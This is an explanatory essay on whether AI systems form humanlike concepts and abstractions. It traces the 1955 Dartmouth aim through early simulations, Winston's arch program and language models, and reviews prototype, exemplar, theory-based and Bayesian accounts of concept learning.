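# Whether AI systems form humanlike concepts and abstractions: the 1955 Dartmouth aim and how far it has been met

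## What the 1955 proposal asked for

The Dartmouth proposal is a short research plan, dated 31 August 1955, that gave artificial intelligence its name. Its four authors were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation to help pay for ten people to spend two months of the following summer working on how to make machines intelligent. They hoped to make machines able to form abstractions and concepts, among other abilities.

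A concept here is a mental or computational representation that lets its holder recognise instances of something, draw inferences about them and combine it with other concepts. Someone who has the concept of a chair can recognise a chair whose design they have never seen, expect it to bear their weight, and understand at once what a doll's chair would be. Abstraction is the process of finding what different cases share and ignoring their differences, and the word also covers the resulting general idea. Psychologists and philosophers have several rival accounts of what a concept is. There is a separate dispute over whether machines now form concepts and in what sense those concepts are humanlike. The 1955 proposal is a good place to start on that dispute because its authors meant something fairly specific by these terms.

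### The sentence and the passages around it

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) based *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They proposed to look for ways to make machines "use language, form abstractions and concepts", solve problems that only people could solve at the time, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen team might make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They expected programming to be the main obstacle, because no one yet knew how to make full use of the computers of 1955.

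The sentence doesn't define "concept" or "abstraction". Readers have to look for their meanings in the seven numbered topics that follow it and in each author's statement of his own research plans.

In item 2, on language, the authors speculated that a large part of thought consists of manipulating words by rules. On this view, "forming a generalization consists of admitting a new word and some rules" that connect sentences containing the word with other sentences. For example, a machine that adds the word "mammal" needs rules for inferring "whales suckle their young" from "whales are mammals", and rules for inferring "this is a mammal" from a description of an unfamiliar animal. The concept then consists of the inferences that the word permits. The authors conceded that nobody had made this idea precise or worked out an example.

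In item 3, the authors asked how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons "so as to form concepts". They listed a good deal of earlier work on the problem, some of it their own, which had produced only partial results. Item 6 is vaguer. They wrote that some types of abstraction have a distinct definition and others a less distinct one, but named none of them, and suggested a study of "machine methods of forming abstractions from sensory and other data". This means that the machine must get the general idea from the data, because if a programmer types the idea in, the programmer has already done the abstracting.

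In his own statement, Minsky wrote that it was not difficult to design a machine that learns by trial and error which response to give to which input. But a machine that cannot abstract what it senses can get through a complicated environment "only through painfully slow steps", presumably because every small change of detail makes a new situation. Minsky also wanted the machine to abstract its actions. A "motor abstraction" relates what the machine does to the resulting change in its surroundings, such as pushing something over, whatever the exact movements. If the machine can pair its motor abstractions with its sensory ones, it can work out what it would sense if it acted, without acting. It would then tend to build an abstract model of its environment and try out solutions there first. Researchers now test this idea by looking inside networks that have learned to play games.

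Rochester took a similar picture from the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had suggested that the brain builds little engines that simulate the world to predict it. Data from the environment yield abstractions, which help activate the right engine, and the engine predicts where a proposed action will lead. If the prediction matches the goal, the person acts. A problem that nobody in the culture has solved is harder, because the inherited rules are slightly wrong and someone has to change the engine. Rochester thought that well-guided randomness might produce that change, and he called the aim originality. He was also simulating neurons at IBM to try to make a machine "form and manipulate concepts, abstractions, generalizations, and names".

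Like Minsky, McCarthy had a low opinion of raw trial and error. He wanted to apply it "at a higher level of abstraction", which people often do by stating a conjecture in language and testing it. He planned an artificial language, with notions such as physical object and event, in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress. Shannon's plans in the proposal touched on concepts only indirectly. He wanted to start brain models in very simple environments and gradually increase the difficulty.

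These texts contain a number of separate demands, and a machine could meet one of them while failing another:

- to extract a general idea from sensory or other data, without a programmer supplying it
- to draw inferences with the idea, so that applying it to a case has consequences
- to hold the idea in a network of neuron-like parts
- to predict with it, by running possible actions through an internal model
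- to search with it, so that trial and error ranges over conjectures and not over single movements
- to change the idea, or produce a new one, when the existing ones fail.

The proposal asked for a network as the mechanism but did not require one. Rochester saw two routes to originality, copying the brain and writing programs for some suitable class of problems, and thought either would probably succeed in the end.

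The proposal does not specify how many examples a machine may use, describe a test for whether it has formed a concept, or use the word "humanlike". The closest thing to a standard is a note on the project's mailing list, which defines the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. That standard concerns behaviour, but later critics have often also wanted the machine's concept to have the same structure as a person's, or the machine to learn it the way a person does.

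The meeting, held in the summer of 1956, settled none of this. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that the foundation gave $7,500, half of what the organisers had requested, that most people came for short visits that only partly overlapped, and that there was "no real joint work". The only participants with results from working programs were Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleague Shaw, who had a program for logic, and Arthur Samuel, who had one that learned to play checkers. McCarthy wrote that he and Minsky "had theories". In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, concludes that the meeting brought no dramatic advances but did distinguish the new field from neighbouring ones.

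### Cell assemblies on an IBM computer

Rochester's simulations were already running when the proposal went out. They tested a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had argued in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Neurons that often fire together would therefore form groups, which Hebb called cell assemblies, and each assembly would come to represent a set of similar inputs. If that is right, a brain can acquire something like a concept without anyone supplying it.

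In a 2006 interview (Husbands, *An Interview with John Holland*), John Holland, a young member of the IBM team, traced the work to a visiting lecture on Hebb's theory and remembered at least six or seven trips to Montreal to consult Hebb. French (2023), a former student of Holland's, gives a fuller account in *Reflections on Connectionist Modeling*. According to French, the simulated network had only 69 neurons and at first did not work. Instead of forming assemblies, all the neurons became active whatever the input was. This happens because every connection excites and use only strengthens it, so activity sets off more activity until the network cannot tell one input from another. The team concluded that the model also needed inhibitory connections, which make the receiving neuron less likely to fire and which Hebb's theory lacked. After the team added them, French writes, assemblies formed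 and divided precisely as Hebb had predicted.

The paper's own summary is more reserved. In *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) reported that assemblies formed out of an unorganised net, grew and split, and that the simulation showed a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. But they added that the assemblies "do not yet act just as the theory requires". A summary from the time deserves more trust than a story that a student retold decades later. Holland also remembered two separate models that the team published as a single paper, so French's account may describe one of them better than the other.

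This was a start on the proposal's first and third demands. A network had begun to group its inputs without a programmer defining the groups. The team did not report in its summary that the network could infer anything from a group or use one to solve a problem. Rochester had already admitted in 1955 that too many links between neural activity and problem solving remained unknown.

### Winston's program and the arch

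Learning then became less central to AI research. Holland told Husbands that within a year of Dartmouth, "notions like adaptation simply got shoved off to one side". The dominant approach became symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. But one of its best-known programs did learn. Patrick Winston, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in 1970 for his thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) describe how the program was taught what an arch is.

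The program represents a scene of toy blocks as a network in which the nodes stand for objects and the links for relations such as "supports" or "touches". The lesson has four scenes.

1. Two upright blocks hold up a third. The teacher labels this an arch, and the program stores the description under that name.
2. The same blocks appear, but the uprights touch. The arch is the closest match in the program's memory, so it tentatively gives that answer. The teacher labels the scene as not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds the contact, and marks contact between the uprights as forbidden.
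3. The uprights no longer support the top block. The teacher again labels the scene as not an arch, and the program marks support as compulsory.
4. A wedge replaces the brick on top, and the teacher accepts this as an arch. The program could record "brick or wedge", but Winston's strategy is to find the smallest class already in memory that includes both. That class is "prism".

The program ends up defining an arch as two upright blocks that do not touch and that hold up a prism. If the teacher had also put a pyramid on top and called that an arch, the program would have widened "prism" to "object".

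Winston called scenes like the second and third "near misses" because they fail to be arches by a single difference. The program uses that difference to identify exactly which part of its description to change. "This is not 10,000 trials," Winston said many years later in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*.

The program could also use the concept. Before the lesson, it would have described a scene of nine blocks as an almost useless tangle of relations. Afterward, it could describe the scene in terms of the arches in it. Minsky and Papert thought the great advantage of having a description, and not just a skill, was that a program can compare descriptions, make deductions from them and combine several into a new concept. That comes much closer to the inferences of item 2 than the cell assemblies did.

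They openly acknowledged the program's limits. It started with what they called "innate ideas", including the ability to recognise contact and support and a stock of classes such as "prism". A teacher who gave the examples in the wrong order could permanently disrupt its learning. The finished definition of an arch contains no notion of a passage or hole, which most people would consider the point of an arch. Freiling's *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures*, an MIT working paper, later proposed improving the program by representing what objects are for. The program could learn from four scenes only because people had done much of the abstracting beforehand.

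### Neural networks and language models

Minsky and Papert criticized the alternative, learning by gradually adjusting numbers. They argued that it produces an array of values in which no single number means anything by itself, and that higher-level processes can do little with such an array. People still raise this objection, and it is why they now study what goes on inside networks. Minsky and Papert also suspected that no workable learning method existed for networks with many layers, but backpropagation, a method that spread in the mid-1980s, proved them wrong. French, then a graduate student, programmed it and found that it ran "as slow as molasses" but worked.

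A modern neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers, that loosely imitate neurons. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training sets these strengths, which are called weights. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with more examples. Winston's program had needed four scenes, but French writes that the networks of the 1980s had to be trained on the same items thousands and sometimes hundreds of thousands of times, and that learning a second set of patterns often erased the first.

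A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of data to predict text, and often images. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring method, to compare such systems with one another or with people. They distinguish performance, the score, from competence, the general ability the problems are meant to measure, because a system can score well without having that ability.

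### The verdict of 2021 and 2023

Mitchell, who has worked on concepts and abstraction since 1984, quoted the Dartmouth sentence in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Mitchell judged that all of its topics remained open and that no AI system of the day was "anywhere close to a capability of forming humanlike abstractions or analogies". For example, a vision system could label a photograph of the Golden Gate as "a bridge", but people also understand the bridge of a nose, a bridge loan and bridging the gender gap, and they know what would happen to someone who drove across a raised drawbridge. Mitchell attributed AI's brittleness, its tendency to fail in situations unlike those in its training, at least partly to the lack of such knowledge.

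Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence Still Can't Form Concepts* (Mols, 2023) repeated this judgement, calling the problem of forming concepts fundamentally unsolved. Mols interviewed Mitchell for *Communications of the ACM* (CACM), the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Mitchell added a condition that is absent from the 1955 text: "The essence of abstraction and analogy is few-shot learning". Few-shot learning means learning from a handful of examples, so a system that needs tens of thousands fails the condition. The condition is reasonable if the aim is to match how people learn, but it is too strict as a reading of the Dartmouth aim, although Minsky's complaint about painfully slow steps lends that reading some support. Rochester's wish for ideas that nobody has had before goes beyond anything Mitchell required.

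The interview is milder than its headline. Mitchell had tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on letter-string puzzles. She found that it solved some of them and had learned the concept of a successor, though not robustly. She had also seen evidence of GPT "building simple internal models of situations", which is a modest form of what Minsky wanted. She was more sceptical about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The best program in the latest competition had solved 20% of them, largely by brute-force search, and Mitchell was "pretty convinced" that models of the GPT type would not solve such puzzles very soon. Reasoning models have since scored far higher on ARC and on harder versions of it.

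Other researchers disagreed with the verdict even then. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023), published the same year, describes a heated argument in the field over whether such models understand language in any humanlike sense, and sets out the case on each side. Both verdicts were about the systems of their time. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the first reasoning models came out more than a year after the interview.

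## What a concept is

Mitchell's 2021 conclusion was about humanlike abstractions, but the 2023 headline was that AI cannot form concepts at all. Whether the first claim supports the second depends on what a concept is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. Most cognitive scientists think it is a mental representation. Some philosophers think it is only an ability, so that having the concept of a bird means being able to tell birds from other things and to draw certain inferences about them.

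Whether concepts are abilities or representations affects how we can tell if a machine has them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people may reasonably say a chess program thinks it should bring its queen out early, even when they know from the code that it contains no representation with that content. The program's play is all the evidence anyone needs if concepts are abilities, but someone has to look inside the program if they are representations. Those who favour representations disagree about what the representation of a bird contains.

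### Definitions

On the classical view, a concept contains a definition. *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a classical analysis as a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For the concept of a bird, this means that every bird meets all the conditions and anything that meets them all is a bird. By the end of its training, Winston's program had a definition of this kind for "arch". Part of the view's appeal is that one set of conditions explains how a learner acquires the concept (by putting the conditions together), how the learner classifies an animal (by checking them), and what the word "bird" refers to.

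People can work with definitions. In a 1956 study, Jerome Bruner and two colleagues showed students an array of 81 figures, told them that one belonged to class A, and let them ask about others until they found the rule. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) recounts that the students tended to find rules of the form "this and this and this" easiest. Laws often have that form. Hampton once sat on a London jury that could convict someone of receiving stolen goods only if the accused had the property, it had been stolen, and the accused knew it was stolen.

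But most everyday words don't seem to have definitions. Philosophers have failed to agree on a definition of "knowledge" since Edmund Gettier undermined the traditional one in 1963. For a doctoral thesis, Hampton interviewed people at length about eight category words. Only half of the words had features that could serve as a rule for membership, and the people interviewed could not identify those features. "Bird" fits the classical view unusually well, because birds are biologically distinct and share several features that no bird lacks. Even so, a definition doesn't explain why people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, or why they classify typical members of a category more quickly.

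### Prototypes

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that categories are organised around their clearest cases. This work led to a theory in which the concept of a bird is a summary of what birds tend to be like: small, feathered, able to fly, and so on. An animal counts as a bird if it is similar enough to the summary, and no single feature is required.

The classic evidence comes from Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*. They took 20 items from each of six categories, such as fruit, furniture and vehicles, and had 400 psychology students list attributes, with a minute and a half per item. They scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the scores of each item's attributes, so an item with a high total shares a lot with the rest of its category.

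In four of the categories only one attribute belonged to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. The totals also closely tracked how typical other people had judged the items to be, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. For pictures of chairs, the correlation was 0.81. Rosch and Mervis noticed that people who heard about these results still insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common. They explained that people think of typical members, which do share many attributes, and so feel sure that a definition exists. The five most typical vehicles, including cars and buses, shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical, including elevators, shared 2.

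The lack of attributes common to all members of a category is stronger evidence against the view that concepts are definitions than typicality ratings are, because typicality also varies within categories that have definitions. As Hampton points out, some British citizens are more typical than others, although the law defines who is a citizen.

Prototypes don't easily explain some considered judgements. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Prototypes also don't combine neatly. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, but neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is. Some concepts, such as "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday", seem to have no prototype.

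Hampton replies that people combine "pet" and "fish" by pooling the features of both concepts and discarding those that clash, so they don't think of a pet fish as living in the ocean or being cuddly. Everyday reasoning also goes wrong in the way one would expect if people were comparing features. People agree that a child's car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but most deny that the car seat is furniture, which would be inconsistent if they were applying strict definitions.

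### Stored examples

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people may not form a summary of a category at all. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended their idea into the best-known exemplar model. According to *The generalized context model* (2012), people represent birds by remembering the many sparrows, robins, eagles and ostriches they have seen, and they classify a new animal by its similarity to these examples, or exemplars.

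The model treats each example as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as size and shape. Similarity falls off with distance:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The number c sets how steeply it falls. To get the chance that someone puts a new item in category A, the model adds up its similarities to all the stored members of A and divides by its summed similarity to everything stored:

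P(A) = A's summed similarity ÷ (A's summed similarity + B's summed similarity)

Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, writes the similarity formula without c, which is equivalent to setting c to 1. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, include c as a "specificity" parameter and square the distance.

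Suppose that someone remembers two birds and two bats, and a small animal flits past at dusk. With c = 1:

| Stored example | Distance from the new animal | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 | 1 | 0.368 |
| Bird 2 | 2 | 0.135 |
| Bat 1 | 2 | 0.135 |
| Bat 2 | 3 | 0.050 |

The similarities add up to 0.503 for the birds and 0.185 for the bats. The chance of the answer "bird" is therefore 0.503 ÷ 0.688, or about 0.73. If c is 2, similarity falls more steeply with distance, so the nearest example counts for more and the chance rises to 0.88. If c is 0, distance makes no difference and the chance is 0.5.

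Distances also depend on what the person is attending to. In Medin and Schaffer's example, a human and a mannequin are very similar when the context draws attention to bodily shape, but very different when it draws attention to being alive.

The model's most striking success is reproducing an effect that looks like proof of prototypes. In an experiment that Nosofsky reanalysed, people learned to assign descriptions of individuals to one of two clubs by age, education and marital status. The perfectly typical member of each club never appeared in training, yet people later classified these two most confidently. When asked which descriptions they had seen before, they were most confident about those they had seen often. Other researchers had concluded that people must store both the instances and something more abstract.

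Nosofsky's model stores only instances, and with a single adjustable number it predicted both results. It classifies a description by its similarity to the stored members of one club relative to those of the other. This relative similarity is extreme for the typical member, which differs in just one respect from each of several stored members of its own club and in more respects from those of the other. Recognition depends on total similarity to everything in memory, which is highest for the descriptions that came up often. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, showed something similar with a simulated memory that held only separate traces of experiences. Given a category's name, the simulation could retrieve an abstracted prototype that it had never stored.

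A weakness of exemplar models is that much of their support comes from experiments on artificial categories with few members. Gregory Murphy, a psychologist, doubts that we can learn much about ordinary concepts from such experiments, according to Metapsychology's review of *The Big Book of Concepts*. Murphy also thinks that exemplar models explain less about how infants learn concepts or how people extend what they know from one case to another.

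Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, tested prototype and exemplar models on images closer to what people see in ordinary life. They collected more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, including birds, and used neural networks to represent each photograph as a point in a space. With these representations, the two kinds of model predicted people's answers about equally well.

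People may not all represent concepts in the same way. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* describes an experiment in which 71 people learned categories of animals. A prototype model best fitted the answers of 58% of them and an exemplar model those of 20%, while neither model did better than chance for another 21%.

### Theories

Prototype and exemplar models both rely on similarity, and the altered dog suggests that similarity isn't enough. Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that explanatory knowledge holds a concept together. Someone with the concept of a bird believes that wings are for flying, that birds hatch from eggs laid by other birds, and that something inside the animal makes it what it is. These beliefs work like a small scientific theory. Even a child can infer from them that surgery can't change an animal's species.

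The developmental psychologist Susan Carey has used the comparison with science to explain how concepts change. Young children do not separate weight from density, or air from nothing. When they learn to, they seem to replace one theory of matter with another rather than just add facts to the old one. This is among the more convincing cases of radical change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several of the field's other central examples are in dispute.

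The main difficulty is that if a concept depends on the theory around it, people with different theories have different concepts. An ornithologist and a six-year-old believe very different things about birds, so it would seem that they can't disagree about whether penguins are birds, because each means something different by "bird".

### Atoms

The philosopher Jerry Fodor avoided this result by denying that the concept has any internal structure. On his view, "bird" in the mind is like a label, and it means *bird* because it is lawfully connected to birds in the world. Beliefs about birds are separate from the concept, so the ornithologist and the child share it even though they disagree about the facts.

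This fits how people treat mistakes. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined discovering that a man called Schmidt, not Kurt Gödel, had proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, even though the one thing most people believe about him would be false. Similarly, someone who thinks snakes are slimy is still thinking of snakes, but is wrong about them.

But a bare label does not explain typicality or inference. It also makes error hard to explain. If a bat at dusk regularly triggers the concept, a defender has to explain why the concept means *bird* and not *bird or bat at dusk*. Fodor's view also led him to argue, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* records, that all lexical concepts, roughly those that a single word expresses, are innate. He reasoned that learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it, and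 that the correct hypothesis already contains the concept. A learner can assemble a complex concept from its parts, but on Fodor's view lexical concepts have no parts.

If that argument were sound, no one could learn a new basic concept from data, and the Dartmouth aim would have required machines to do something that people can't do either. Few researchers accept it. People get the concept of purgatory, for example, from books and sermons. Fodor himself later said that people acquire concepts without either learning them or being born with them, through a merely biological process.

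Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, combine the rival accounts by treating a concept as an atomic label linked to several kinds of structure. The label would fix what someone is thinking about, a prototype would handle quick recognition, and a theory would handle hard cases. This fits the evidence best, since the same person will recognize a robin at a glance by its looks and then deny that surgery could turn it into a bat. The philosopher Edouard Machery draws a more radical conclusion from the same variety: psychologists should stop talking about concepts and refer only to prototypes, theories and the other structures. On either view, a machine that gives humanlike typicality ratings has passed a test of only one component, the prototype.

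### Kinds of abstraction

"Abstraction" also covers operations that have little in common. The simplest is dropping features. Someone who has seen a robin, a gull and an ostrich can ignore colour, size and flight but keep the feathers and beak. Winston's program did this when it replaced "brick" and "wedge" with "prism".

Finding a shared relation is different from deleting details. A bird's nest and a rabbit's burrow look nothing alike, but both are places where an animal raises its young. Deleting details from a nest can't produce that idea, because the idea concerns how the nest relates to the bird. Analogies depend on matching such relations.

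A person can also abstract by writing a general procedure. A birdwatcher can sort a list of sightings by wingspan by comparing neighbouring entries, swapping any pair in the wrong order, and repeating until nothing needs swapping. The same steps will sort books by height, and they will work on cases nobody has seen yet.

People are much better at some kinds of abstraction than others. Hampton describes a 1968 experiment in which Michael Posner and Steven Keele made categories by distorting random patterns of nine dots. People learned the categories fairly easily and could later classify the original patterns without having seen them. But people usually have great difficulty finding the rule when class A consists of everything with at least two out of three given features. Like the dot categories, this class has no single required feature, yet its rule can be written in one line of code. A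 poor result on one kind of abstraction is therefore weak evidence about the others, in people or in machines.

### Three senses of "humanlike"

A machine's concept of a bird might be humanlike in behaviour, if the machine sorts animals and draws conclusions about them as people do. It might be humanlike in structure, if the machine organises the information it stores as a person does. Or it might be humanlike in how it was learned, if the machine acquired it from the kind and amount of experience a child has.

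Matching people's behaviour on a task does not require having their concepts. After long training, some pigeons can detect cancerous tissue in X-rays about as well as human pathologists, but they presumably have no theory of disease. Similarly, the best image-recognition networks are about as accurate as people on the photographs that Battleday and colleagues used. But the networks learn from enormous collections of images, and the researchers say it is unclear how far the networks categorise or learn features in the way people do.

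Two learners can also share a structure and behave differently. In the bird-and-bat example, a learner with c = 1 answers "bird" 73% of the time and one with c = 2 answers "bird" 88% of the time, although both store the same four animals and use the same formula. Learners who go through the same kind of training can still end up with different structures. All 71 people in the animal experiment were trained in the same way, but different models best fitted different people.

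Which sense of "concept" matters depends on why someone is asking. A user cares about how a system behaves, including in situations no one has tested, and its structure matters mainly as a clue to that behaviour. For a psychologist who wants a model of the mind, matching behaviour is not enough, since Nosofsky showed that a model with no prototypes can behave as if it had them.

### Whether a concept has to be humanlike

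The step from "no humanlike concepts" to "no concepts" needs an argument, which would run roughly like this:

1. Human concepts are the only examples that everyone accepts, so they set the standard.
2. They are concepts because of some feature that they have in common. Call it F.
3. So anything that lacks F has no concepts.
4. A system without humanlike concepts lacks F.
5. Therefore, a system without humanlike concepts has no concepts.

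Premise 1 is a reasonable starting point. Premise 2 is doubtful if Machery is right that human concepts are too varied to form one kind. But the argument depends mostly on what F is. If F is the job that concepts do, which is to let their holder recognise instances, draw inferences and combine ideas, then premise 4 is unsupported, because a system might do all of this in a way that no person does. If F is instead something specifically human, premise 4 is easy to defend, but anyone making the argument must also show that nothing can have concepts without F.

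Some philosophers have proposed an F of the second sort. Donald Davidson argued that it is language. He held that a creature can have a belief only if it understands that it could be mistaken, and that it can get the contrast between truth and error only from interpreting other people's speech. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) defines concepts as "recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts", which would exclude any machine that isn't conscious, however well it reasons.

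Animals are a hard case for Davidson. *Jackdaws form categorical prototypes based on experience with category exemplars* reports that, within the first few trials, the birds built an implicit prototype of a category from the examples they had seen. The philosopher Robert Brandom would reply that animals only detect things, as a thermometer detects temperature, and do not reason with what they detect. That may be true of some trained discriminations. But some birds that store food can recover more than 10,000 hidden items in a season, and experiments on one such species show more than detection. The birds fetch perishable food first, and those that have stolen food themselves move their own if another bird has watched them hide it.

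Even if these birds' representations were classed as something less than concepts, they would still explain most of what concepts explain in people, including how information about place, freshness and rivals is combined in a decision. Declining to call them concepts would therefore settle very little.

If infants have no concepts before they have language, it is hard to see what their first words attach to. Fodor and others argued on these grounds that thought must come before speech. Slightly older children have words, but their concepts of weight and density, for example, can differ from an adult's. It would be odd to conclude that these children have no concept of heaviness, and Carey's account of how children get from their early concepts to adult ones requires that they have a concept to start with.

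Experts' concepts can also differ from ordinary people's. Unlike zoologists, many psychology undergraduates apparently believe that spiders are insects. Zoologists also group penguins with ostriches and whales with bats, for reasons that have little to do with appearance. Laypeople defer to zoologists on these points, even though the two groups' concepts can differ in behaviour, structure and route of learning, all three together.

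The zoologist example shows that one concept can be very unlike the usual one and still be a concept. But the zoologist also has the everyday concept of a bird, and shares a language and thousands of other concepts with everyone else, so the example doesn't show that a mind unlike ours throughout would have any concepts.

Brandom's thermometer example suggests a better requirement than likeness to people. Something that responds to birds but can't infer anything from the fact that an animal is a bird, or combine that idea with others, lacks the concept. This requirement applies equally to a pigeon, a person and a language model, and we can test for inference and combination directly. Evidence that a model's concepts differ from ours counts against Mitchell's humanlike version of the aim, but without further argument it doesn't count against the 1955 wording, which asked only for concepts.

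## Learning a concept from a few examples

Winston's program learned what an arch is from four scenes, but a teacher had chosen the scenes and told the program that two of them were not arches. Children rarely get that kind of help. A parent points at a robin and says "bird", but hardly ever lists things that aren't birds.

Examples alone can't settle what a word means. A robin, a gull and a sparrow are all birds, but they are also all animals, all smaller than a cow, and perhaps all things a child saw before lunch. As Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a learner has to work out which resemblances matter. More examples rule out some meanings, but infinitely many still fit.

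Yet children can attach a new word to the right kind of thing after hearing it once or twice, so they must already expect some meanings more than others. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes two such expectations: that things with the same name have the same shape, whatever their colour or texture, and that each object has only one name. Probabilistic models of learning represent such expectations as a prior, which is the weight a learner gives each possible meaning before seeing any examples.

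### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum (1999) studied people's priors with a game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, then rates how likely the program is to accept others.

Eight people played the game. Those who saw only 16 gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they thought 8 was somewhat more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated powers of two as close to certain and all other numbers as close to impossible. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers in that range, and their ratings fell below one half about two or three numbers outside it.

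Logic doesn't require any of these answers. The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also all even, and they fit "all powers of two, except 32 or 4". Tenenbaum explained people's choices with Bayes' rule, which multiplies two quantities for each hypothesis:

probability after the examples ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood is the chance of seeing these examples if the hypothesis is true. If the program accepts k numbers and picks its examples from them at random, each example has a 1/k chance of being picked. The likelihood of n examples is then (1/k)ⁿ, or zero if any example breaks the rule.

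There are 6 powers of two from 2 to 100, and 50 even numbers. The example 16 therefore has a likelihood of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", which favours the powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. With 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. It would be a remarkable coincidence for a program that accepts every even number to produce four powers of two in a row. (Anyone who counts 1 as a power of two gets ratios of about 7 and 2,600.)

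To predict whether the program will accept a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. If these two hypotheses were the only ones and had equal priors, the chance that the program accepts 10 would be about 11% after the first example and 0.02% after all four. Tenenbaum's full model has 5,083 hypotheses, including squares, primes, multiples, numbers with the same last digit, and every range of consecutive numbers. After one example, many of them are still plausible, and a number close to 16 belongs to more of them than a distant one does, so the predicted probability falls with distance from 16. After four powers of two, one hypothesis has most of the probability, so the predictions look like a rule. The same calculation can therefore produce predictions based on similarity, as exemplar models do, and predictions with a sharp boundary, as a definition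 does.

Likelihood alone isn't enough to identify the right concept, though. "All powers of two, except 32 or 4" covers only four numbers, while "powers of two" covers six, so the first hypothesis has a likelihood (6/4)⁴, or about five, times as high on the four examples. Only a low prior can outweigh that advantage. Tenenbaum left this hypothesis off his model's list.

The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version that used similarity alone and 47% for one that always chose the narrowest rule. But eight people is a small sample, and the model has since been less accurate. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) found a correlation of 0.66 between its predictions and people's answers on a later collection of 255 sets of examples, which corresponds to about 44% of the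 variation. Given 66 and 78, for example, the model favours "multiples of 6", which most people miss. The general account of why a few examples can be enough still looks right, but Tenenbaum's hypotheses and priors only roughly match the ones people use.

### Handwritten characters

Listing hypotheses by hand is practical for numbers up to 100 but not for most things people learn to recognise. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) instead gave a program a general method for constructing hypotheses. They tested it on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Twenty people drew each character, and the collection includes their pen movements as well as the finished images.

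The model, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a small program for drawing it. It constructs a new character and draws it as follows:

1. It chooses how many strokes the character has, and how many simple pen movements make up each stroke.
2. It picks the movements from a library that it has learned from other alphabets.
3. It decides how the strokes connect. A stroke may begin at the start or end of an earlier one, somewhere along it, or independently.
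4. It runs the program, with small random variations in the movements and in the overall position and slant, and puts ink on the page.

The first three steps define the character. Repeating the fourth gives a different example of it, much as a person's handwriting varies when they write the same letter again.

To learn a character from one image, the model searches for drawing programs that could have produced the image and keeps the best five. To compare a second image, it adjusts those programs slightly and calculates how probable they make the new image. If the probability is high, the two images probably show the same character.

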